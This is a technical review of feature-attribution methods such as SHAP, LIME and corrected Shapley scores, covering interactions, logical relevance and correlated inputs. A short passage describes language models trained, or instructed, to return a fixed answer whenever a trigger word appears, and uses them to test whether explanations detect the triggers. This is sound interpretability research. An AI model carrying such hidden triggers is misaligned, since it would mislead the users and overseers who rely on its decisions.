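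An even split is reasonable if the aim is to divide the output without favouring either input, but it doesn't answer other questions about importance. Replacing x₁ with its average lowers the output by 3, from 6 to 3, and raising x₁ by one also changes the output by 3, but the SHAP value for x₁ is 2. If both inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, LIME without binning and with the default kernel width gives slopes of about 1.9 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, although the model's slopes at this case are 3 and 2.

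The SHAP values for a single case can't show whether a model has an interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages 1. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the product x₁x₂ and the linear model 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 2.5 both output 6. They also have the same average output and the same SHAP values, 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. But raising x₁ by one increases the linear model's output to 8 and the product to 9.

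A model with a pair term can represent this function as a single joint term worth 6 or as the four parts above. The predictions are the same either way, so even the effects read directly from the model depend on which form it uses. Tan and colleagues mention an analysis of hospital data in which the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed significantly after researchers moved its separate effects out of the interaction terms. Someone reading an explainable boosting machine with pair terms therefore needs to know how the software divided the effects between the curves and the heat maps.

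### Giving interactions their own numbers

Bordt and von Luxburg extend Shapley values by giving groups of inputs their own numbers. An order-1 explanation is ordinary SHAP, order 2 adds a number for every pair of inputs, and order 3 adds one for every group of three. They prove that these explanations recover an additive model exactly if their order is at least that of the model's largest interaction. For the product, an order-2 explanation gives 1 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and 2 to the pair.

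The theorem applies to marginal SHAP whether or not the inputs are correlated. "Exactly" means that the explanation recovers one particular way of writing the model, in which each effect is measured against the background data. Even if the modeller wrote the product as a single joint term, the explanation divides it into separate and joint effects.

If the explanation's order is too low, it includes the effects of higher-order interactions in the lower-order terms. Users can sometimes see this in the usual plot of an input's SHAP values against its values. For an additive model without interactions, the points lie on a single curve. With interactions, data points with the same input value can have different SHAP values, so they scatter around the curve.

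Higher-order explanations quickly become long. With ten inputs, an explanation has 10 numbers at order 1, 55 at order 2, 385 at order 4, and 1,023 when complete. In a user study by Tan and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of non-additive ones, even though explanations that modelled interactions tended to be more accurate.

Bordt and von Luxburg's software also requires a lot of computation, because it evaluates every set of known inputs and the number of sets doubles with each additional input. It estimates the average output for each set from a sample of background cases. The researchers tested it on checkerboard functions, whose output switches between 0 and 1 whenever an input crosses into the next square. With enough background cases, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction,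 but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of cases. When the sample was too small, the software reported nonexistent effects for single inputs and small groups of inputs.

These larger explanations matter more for some models than for others. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many inputs. Nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past cases, had even more interactions in some tests but were often less accurate than an additive model without interactions.

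### Networks built to follow a known rule

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested explanation methods on small neural networks that they built by hand to include interactions, so they knew exactly how each network worked. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods. Shapley sampling estimates the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP, but by revealing the inputs in random orders.

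| What the network does | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds weighted inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Changes an input's weight according to a category | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Lets one input cancel another | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Applies an AND rule | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Applies an OR rule | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of KernelSHAP and LIME on non-linear networks to the methods' use of linear fits. This can't fully explain KernelSHAP's weakness, because its regression returns exact Shapley values once it includes every subset of the inputs. The AND and OR networks had ten inputs and therefore only 1,024 subsets. The gap between 0.355 and 0.010 is more likely to be estimation error from sampling too few subsets.

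The errors in the second row partly reflect how the test defines true importance. Suppose a network multiplies salary by 1 for younger applicants and by 3 for older ones. For an older applicant with a salary of 2, the output is 6. Relative to a baseline of zero salary and the younger group, the exact Shapley values are 4 for salary and 2 for age group. But multiplying each input's slope by its value gave zero error in this test, so the test's definition must assign all 6 points to salary, and exact Shapley values would be counted as errors.

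Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that followed the trigger most reliably, removing one word at a time assigned all of the importance to the trigger. Shapley sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37% and KernelSHAP 14%. Since removing any other word had almost no effect, KernelSHAP's low share again looks like an estimation problem.

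### Finding planted pairs and triggers

Methods that measure interactions between pairs of inputs directly do well in tests where the interacting pairs are known. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested a pairwise extension of Shapley values on eight-input formulas with known interactions. The method found every interacting pair when applied to the formulas themselves. On random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on data from the formulas, 94% to 95% of its top-ranked pairs were correct. Some of the errors may come from the trained models, which can learn interactions that the formulas don't contain.

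In four real datasets, Oh also looked for pairs of inputs with nearly equal SHAP values, and sorted the inputs by whether they acted alone or had their effect strengthened, replaced, blocked or reversed by other inputs. In 45% to 57% of the pairs, the two inputs fell into different categories. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30. A single SHAP value for smoking combines that part with the effect of smoking on its own.

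*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) tested explanations of decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The models read routine clinical notes and judged how urgent each case was. Delaunay planted trigger words in the instructions rather than training them into the models. A typical instruction was to classify a note as urgent if it contained the word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. Other instructions required either of two words, any of three, or both words of a pair.

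Delaunay explained only cases in which the model had followed the rule, taking the first six for each type of rule and each of six models. This avoids counting an explanation as wrong when the model hadn't followed the rule in the first place. However, the model may have stopped following the rule once the explanation method deleted words from the note.

The scores below show what share of the top-ranked words were real triggers:

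| Rule | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.74 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Any of three words | 0.49 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Both of two words | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

With a single trigger, every method scored at least 0.95. The either-or rules are harder because deleting one trigger hardly changes the answer if another remains. LIME gives the most weight to copies with few words removed, and these often still contain a second trigger. KernelSHAP also gives substantial weight to copies that keep only a few words, where a single trigger can change the answer.

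KernelSHAP can identify two trigger words but not the rule that connects them. If both words are present and together raise the probability from 0 to 1, each gets ½ whether the model needs both or only one. The pair effect, which is the output with both words minus the outputs with each word alone plus the output with neither, distinguishes the two rules. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if the model needs both words, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either is enough.

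Delaunay calculated pair effects for the five top-ranked words in each note. On the probability scale, these effects identified the correct pair and rule in 100% of evaluations when the model needed both words, and in 88% when either of two was enough. On the log-odds scale, the figures were 91% and 98%. Probabilities near 1 make it hard to see the effect of a second sufficient word, while log-odds exaggerate small differences between probabilities near 0.

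The sign of a pair effect is less informative when a condition is unmet. Oh gives an example with two inputs that each exceed 0.5 half the time. If the model needs only one high input and both are high, the pair effect is −0.25, and either input could replace the other. The pair effect is also −0.25 if the model needs both and only one is high, but here the low input blocks the high one. Telling these cases apart also requires knowing what the other inputs do on their own.

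Delaunay then tested whether pair effects help predict a model's behaviour. Four other language models predicted one decision model's answers on 55 test notes without seeing the rule. The largest, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time both with no explanation and with SHAP values for single words. Adding the signs of the pair effects raised its accuracy to 98%. A second model's accuracy rose from 80% to 96%, but the other two improved by less than two percentage points or not at all.

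## Logical rules and small decision trees

A small decision tree is as transparent as a linear model, but it consists of if-then rules instead of coefficients or curves, and each prediction follows from one of those rules. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use such rules to define true importance without a baseline. Under their definition, an input matters to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. Even exact Shapley values often fail this standard. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether this is a fault in SHAP.

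### Minimal sufficient sets

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing its inputs at their values in the given case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if removing any input makes it insufficient.

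Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job (x₁ = 1) or a guarantor (x₂ = 1). One applicant has a job but no guarantor. The job alone is enough for approval, so the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant for this applicant. For someone with neither, the refusal depends on both inputs, so both are relevant.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output for the first applicant is:

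- 0.75 with nothing known
- 1 with only the job known
- 0.5 with only the lack of a guarantor known
- 1 with both known

The SHAP values are therefore

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = +0.375

φ₂ = ½ (0.5 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = −0.125

SHAP gives a missing guarantor a negative value for an applicant whose approval didn't depend on having one. The SHAP values are exact, so estimation error doesn't explain this, and the inputs are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

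### A relevant input with a SHAP value of zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, give an example in which SHAP gives no importance to the only input that matters. An imaginary college's decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts 1 for honors students. For other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for the remaining arts students, and 0 for those outside the arts.

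The case is an honors student from an urban household who studies science. Honors status alone guarantees a prediction of 1, so it is the only relevant input. With three fields of study, there are 12 possible students, all equally likely. The table shows what happens when honors status is revealed.

| Already known | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
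| Urban | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Urban and science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel out exactly, so honors status gets a SHAP value of 0. The urban household gets +0.08 and science gets −0.5.

If the 4 and 7 in the tree become 2 and 3, the SHAP values change to +0.28 for honors status, −0.22 for science and +0.03 for the urban household. Honors status moves from last place to first, although the two trees treat honors students identically.

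*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a smaller example. The output is 1 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise it is 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. When both inputs are 1, x₁ = 1 is enough to fix the output at 1, but the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

This tree is simple enough to show how much depends on the background data. If a share p of cases has x₁ = 1 and, independently, a share q has x₂ = 1, then

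φ₁ = ½ (1 − p)(1 − 2q)

φ₂ = (1 − p)(1 − q)

The value for x₁ is zero only if exactly half of the cases have x₂ = 1 (or if every case has x₁ = 1), so the zero is a coincidence of the equal-likelihood assumption. The wrong ranking is more robust, because x₂ outranks x₁ unless at least three-quarters of the cases have x₂ = 1.

When the output is a number, relevance also depends on an arbitrary choice of how large a change must be to count. Létoffé and colleagues treat changes of up to and including 0.5 as no change. By that rule, an output of 1.5 counts as the same as 1, so x₂ = 1 is also sufficient and x₂ is relevant after all. Their argument needs a smaller threshold. A later paper by the same researchers avoids the problem by requiring the outputs to be equal.

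### How often the rankings fail

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, which are rules that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Each function has 16 possible cases. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant input got a non-zero SHAP value in at least one case. In 61.72%, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one, and in 11.90%, a relevant input got a value of zero. In 3.96%, a relevant input got zero while an irrelevant one did not.

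A function counts toward these percentages if an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one in even one of its 16 cases, so the problem is less frequent than they suggest. It occurred in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 cases, or about 10%.

In more than 1,500 cases, every irrelevant input outranked every relevant one by absolute score. In one of these, three inputs together guaranteed the output and the fourth was irrelevant. The relevant inputs got +0.12 each, and the irrelevant one got −0.17.

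The researchers also trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no inputs and checked every possible case. The last column of the table covers the top two inputs for the six-input trees and the top three for the others.

| Dataset | Inputs | Cases | Irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | Most top-ranked inputs are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
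| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 1.2% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 25.8% |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

Across the six trees, the ranking failed in 31% of cases. No relevant input got a SHAP value of exactly zero, so such zeros may be rare in trees learned from data.

In a separate test on the same trees, the SHAP software matched the order of the exact Shapley values in only 3.5% of cases. This is surprising, because with ten inputs or fewer the software can evaluate every set of known inputs. Ties may explain much of the result. Yes-or-no rules often treat several inputs alike, which gives them equal Shapley values. The software computed its averages from a random sample of cases, and a small error in those averages is enough to put tied inputs in an arbitrary order.

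A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that some Boolean functions have such failures at every number of inputs above two or three. The proof constructs examples, so it doesn't show how common the failures are. Later work by the same group found similar failures in models with numerical inputs and continuous outputs.

### Average effect or logical necessity

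SHAP measures how much each input changes the average output, not whether that input guarantees the prediction. If a lender knows only that an applicant has no guarantor, the chance of approval falls from 75% to 50%. If the lender already knows that the applicant has a job, the missing guarantor changes nothing. SHAP averages the two changes, −0.25 and 0, to get −0.125, which is the correct value for the quantity it measures.

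*Null importance* (2026) argues that what a zero Shapley value means depends entirely on the payoff function, v in the Shapley formula. It also distinguishes an input's average contribution over all sets of known inputs from its contribution once every other input is known. An input can contribute on average but add nothing once all the others are known.

The college example looks less absurd in this light. The student's prediction of 1 is below the average of 1.42, and the SHAP values have to account for the difference. Honors status doesn't clearly lower the prediction, since it raises predictions for science students. This student differs from those with 4 or 7 activities at least partly in not studying arts, so a negative value for science is a reasonable explanation of why her prediction is below average.

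A relevant input can get a SHAP value of 0 in a linear model too. Suppose the lender from the first section, which gives 2 points per job year and 1 per customer year, approves applicants with at least 9 points. Someone with 4 job years and 5 customer years scores 13. With no job years, the applicant would score 5 and be refused, yet job years get a SHAP value of 0 because SHAP measures from the average, which is 4 job years. Few people who knew this would call the zero a mistake.

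In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that the two measures can't be compared. They answer that an irrelevant input plays no part in either keeping or changing the prediction, so it should get no importance. They prove that a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant input. In the college example, honors status is the only input that can change the prediction on its own, yet SHAP gives it zero.

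The critics also point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose earlier work SHAP builds on, said a contribution of zero means that an input has no influence on the prediction. The Shapley formula guarantees only the converse, that an input gets zero if it never changes the average. An input can also get zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out, as happens with honors status.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raised a related worry before this dispute began. It argued that the game behind the Shapley value doesn't match how people use the results, and advised against such explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

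The reply is right that exact SHAP values are not miscalculated, but, as the critics argue, nobody should use them to decide which inputs a prediction depended on. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), the critics now also call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their examples don't justify that for every use. Researchers who report average effects across a dataset, for instance, make no claim about what guarantees any one prediction.

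### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics' repair keeps the Shapley formula and changes the payoff function. Instead of the average output, they use

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

An input's corrected score is then the share of orders in which the prediction becomes guaranteed when that input is revealed. This is the same calculation as the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures a voter's power by how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

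For the applicant with a job and no guarantor, the corrected scores are 1 for the job and 0 for the guarantor. In both versions of the college tree, honors status gets 1 and the other inputs get 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that an input's corrected score is zero if and only if the input is irrelevant.

The corrected scores leave out much of what people want from SHAP. They are never negative, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the output. They add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the prediction and the average. They also don't measure the size of an input's effect. Under the lender's rule with a cut-off of 9, an applicant with 3 job years and 5 customer years scores 11. Setting either input to zero would get the applicant refused, so the only sufficient set contains both inputs, and each gets ½. Other coefficients would give the same scores as long as setting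 either input to zero still reversed the decision. For a linear model, the corrected scores therefore give little information about the order or size of the contributions and none about their sign.

Corrected scores are also harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought a repair was unlikely for one class of logical circuits, which includes binary decision trees. Fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values on these circuits, but a fast way to compute corrected scores would also decide whether an input is relevant. That problem is NP-complete, so no fast method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Létoffé and colleagues later confirmed that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for the same class.

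Checking whether a set is sufficient is easier for an individual decision tree than for the class as a whole, because the set is sufficient if every leaf that can still be reached gives the same prediction. An exact corrected score still requires checking many sets. Létoffé and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of a full table of the model's outputs, but that table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no input.

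sSHAP, a partial fix that takes less computation, runs the ordinary SHAP software on a new output that is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. In the college example, this gives +0.5 to honors status and 0 to the other inputs. Létoffé and colleagues tested sSHAP on six small trees from *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva. SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP did so in none.

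sSHAP helps with models that have more than two possible outputs, as those trees did. If a model outputs only 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1, sSHAP explains the same function as SHAP, so the applicant without a guarantor still gets −0.125.

Other researchers have looked for a different payoff function. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about assigning responsibility for the answers to database queries, proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value that might avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

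### The comparison in 2026

For larger models, the critics estimate corrected scores with nuSHAP, a program described in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025). It samples random orders of the inputs instead of checking them all. If the model is too complicated to analyse logically, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of cases. It then counts a set of inputs as sufficient if every sampled case with the same values for those inputs also has the same prediction.

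This weaker test can mislead when the sample is ordinary training data with finely measured inputs. If nobody else in the data has an income of exactly $31,427, the test counts income alone as sufficient, regardless of how the model uses it.

Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets. To keep the comparison fair, they ran nuSHAP on the same samples that SHAP had drawn. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gave the most weight to the top three inputs. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods.

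Their figures for interpretable models don't support that conclusion. The last column below shows the average score for two unrelated rankings, calculated from the definition of the measure. The ranges cover SHAP values ranked with and without their signs.

| Model and dataset | Inputs | Average overlap | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Decision tree, mux6 | 6 | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.30 |
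| Logistic regression, corral | 6 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 14 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.13 |

All four averages are well above chance, and agreement is highest for the two decision trees. Ties probably also lower the scores, since nuSHAP gives zero to every irrelevant input and the order among those inputs is arbitrary. Agreement is still poor in some cases. On Adult, the lowest overlap for a single person was 0.05 to 0.08.

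The overlap was lower for most of the complex models. It averaged 0.05 to 0.08 for boosted trees on one dataset and 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The digit score is hard to interpret because two unrelated rankings of several hundred pixels would also score close to zero.

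## Models with correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, three questions about importance can have different answers: which inputs a given model uses, which a retrained model would use, and which actually drive the outcome. Suppose income and monthly spending rise and fall together among a lender's customers. One model may predict repayment from income alone, while another, trained on slightly different records, relies mostly on spending. Possibly neither input is the reason people repay. No single list of importances answers all three questions, and researchers who disagree about SHAP on correlated data are often answering different questions.

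### A model that ignores one of its inputs

The output of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ does not depend on x₂. Suppose both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The best estimate of x₁ from x₂ alone is then r × x₂.

Conditional SHAP uses this estimate when x₁ is missing, and marginal SHAP ignores it. The average outputs are:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
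|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | r x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

With marginal SHAP, revealing x₂ never changes the average, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the whole output. With conditional SHAP, revealing x₂ first moves the average by r x₂, and revealing it second changes nothing:

φ₂ = ½ (r x₂ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − x₁) = ½ r x₂

φ₁ = x₁ − ½ r x₂

If r is 0.8, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, conditional SHAP gives 0.2 to x₁, which the model uses, and 0.8 to x₂, which it ignores. If x₁ is 0.7 instead, its SHAP value is −0.1, although x₁ is above average and raises the output. Both cases get the order and size of the model's own contributions wrong, and the second also gets the sign wrong, even though the SHAP values are calculated exactly.

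When a model uses two correlated inputs, conditional SHAP moves credit between them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, when every input is 1 and every average is 0. Marginal SHAP gives the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation r, conditional SHAP gives 1, 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2, so the values for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5 as r approaches 1.

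### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but treated the inputs as independent to make the computation feasible, which produces marginal SHAP. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) saw this assumption as a source of error when inputs are correlated, and developed better estimates of the conditional averages.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, concluded the opposite, that the shortcut was right and the theory wrong. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, so they measure an input's effect by setting its value and leaving the other inputs alone. Changing x₂ doesn't change the x₁ the model receives, however strongly the two are correlated in the data. Averages computed this way are the marginal ones, and the argument doesn't require knowing how the inputs affect each other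 in the real world.

They also ran both versions on linear models. In one test they drew four measurements at random from a set of 561 derived from smartphone sensors, used three to predict the fourth, and repeated this 1,000 times. They defined the true importance of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the formula for marginal SHAP on a linear model. Marginal SHAP came closer to this value, which shows that the software works but can't settle which definition is better.

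A second objection to conditional SHAP is that it credits inputs the model never uses. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients using lasso regression, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Only three of the ten inputs had non-zero coefficients: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven, including age and sex. Someone checking the model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it used a patient's sex.

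Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate. The simplest method averages the model's output over training cases that share the known values. If nobody else shares any of a patient's exact values, revealing any one input leaves only that patient, so the first input revealed gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every input the same value, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Counting similar values as equal avoids the problem, but the results then depend on how similar the values have to be.

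The main objection to marginal SHAP, which Chen and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues, is that it queries the model on impossible cases. Filling in inputs independently can produce a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. This is harmless for a linear model, because its coefficients apply to every combination of values. A flexible model has no training data for such cases, so its outputs may be arbitrary, but marginal SHAP still includes them in its averages.

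A small example shows what is at stake. Two yes-or-no inputs always agree, and each is 1 half the time. Three models then give identical outputs on every real case. When both inputs are 1, their SHAP values for x₁ and x₂ are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x₂ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| x₁ × x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the models because it depends only on their behaviour on real cases. That seems reasonable if the inputs will always agree. If they stop agreeing, for instance because an applicant changes one, the models will give different answers, and only marginal SHAP indicates this in advance.

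*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, based on what would happen if someone changed an input in the world. Its values depend on why the inputs are correlated. If they share a common cause, changing one doesn't affect the other, and the values equal those of marginal SHAP. In the f = x₁ example, the values also equal those of marginal SHAP if x₁ causes x₂. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ changes x₁ and therefore the output, so x₂ gets the same ½ r x₂ as under conditional SHAP. This version requires knowledge of the causal structure, which users often don't have.

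Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. Their example for marginal SHAP is a logistic regression that predicts defaults on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, then replaced as many as ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that input is set to its average.

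One test of conditional SHAP used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso regression tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can drop a gene that affects the response and keep one that doesn't. Conditional SHAP spreads the credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP's did.

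But Chen and colleagues found that another linear model, the elastic net, did about as well with marginal SHAP, because its training already spreads the coefficients across correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional SHAP calculation took six hours on a laptop. This weakens the practical case for conditional SHAP even in the setting that suits it best.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a source of controversy. For finding out what a given model uses, though, the arguments favour marginal SHAP. It matches the intrinsic explanation of a linear model, measured from the average, and assigns zero importance to an input that can never change the output. Conditional SHAP can reveal that an input the model ignores is correlated with inputs it uses, which matters when checking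 for proxy discrimination. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can show this too.

### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppressor variables are inputs that are unrelated to the outcome but still improve a model's predictions. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient's sex, when a disease is equally common in men and women but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them.

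Suppose the marker is 10 in healthy women and 13 in healthy men, and the disease adds 3. A reading of 13 then means either a sick woman or a healthy man. The following model separates them perfectly:

score = marker − 3 × (1 if male, 0 if female)

Every healthy person scores 10 and every ill person scores 13. The coefficient for sex is three times as large as the one for the marker, even though sex is unrelated to illness.

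If half of the people are men and half of each sex are ill, the average score is 11.5 and the average marker level is 13. A healthy man with a marker level of 13 scores 10. Marginal SHAP gives his marker 0 and his sex −1.5, so it attributes his below-average score entirely to his being male. These values describe the model correctly, but a doctor might wrongly conclude from them that being male protects against the disease. The model's coefficients would mislead a reader in the same way.

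Conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem, although its supporters describe it as true to the data. It gives each input −0.75. Learning only that the patient is male doesn't change his expected score, but learning it after the marker level lowers the expected score from 11.5 to 10.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general result for two inputs. One contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the coefficients of the best linear model have the ratio

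w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

The suppressor therefore has a nonzero coefficient whenever the noises are correlated, and that coefficient can be the larger of the two. LIME and both versions of SHAP also assign importance to the suppressor. So does permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one input's values are shuffled.

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models called the activation pattern. It replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the disease example, this covariance is 0 for sex and 2.25 for the marker.

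Wilming, Budding and colleagues compared these methods on artificial images. They generated 100 datasets, each containing 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left. Noise unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so a model could use the upper-right pixels to cancel the noise in the upper left. They trained logistic regressions and checked whether each method ranked the class-related pixels above the others. A score of 0.5 meant chance and 1 meant perfect separation.

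When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the activation pattern scored close to 1, LIME's median levelled off at around 0.6, and conditional SHAP fell in between. LIME ran with binning turned off, so on a model like this it roughly returns each coefficient times the pixel's spread. Its low score therefore comes mostly from the model's own coefficients and doesn't show that LIME misreported them. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends this kind of test to images whose class depends non-linearly on the pixels.

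These tests count an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome by itself. Wilming and colleagues call this definition preliminary, and there is a good argument against it. Among people with a marker level of 13, every man is healthy and every woman is ill. A doctor who has the test result also needs to know the patient's sex, so it seems odd to call sex unimportant. The definition suits someone looking for correlates of the disease, but not someone deciding what information to collect.

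The activation pattern has the opposite weakness to SHAP. For the model f = x₁, it gives the ignored input x₂ an importance of r, because it measures how inputs vary with the model's output. It therefore can't show which inputs the model uses or which ones cause the outcome.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Two models can predict almost equally well and rank the same inputs in opposite orders. If x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the outputs of 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ have a correlation of 0.99. A small change in the training data could change which of the two models training produces.

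Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They consider rankings of inputs by global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking agrees with the order of importance in the model.
- Stable: the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained.
- Complete: the ranking decides which of any two inputs comes first.

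No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the more important of two inputs can differ from one trained model to another. Suppose income matters more in one model and spending matters more in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

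The theorem rules out a ranking that is right for every model, but it doesn't determine how often rankings change. The 50% chance that the paper often cites applies to inputs that are exactly interchangeable. For example, a linear regression might have two inputs with correlation 0.9, true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted coefficients are then in the wrong order in about a third of samples with 100 training cases, but almost never in samples with 10,000.

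For rankings to change when a model is retrained on the same data, the training also has to involve some randomness. An ordinary linear regression gives the same coefficients every time on the same data, so its ranking can change only when the data change. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a program for building boosted trees, 50 models with different random seeds also gave identical rankings.

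### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, and called a dataset unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which input mattered more. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

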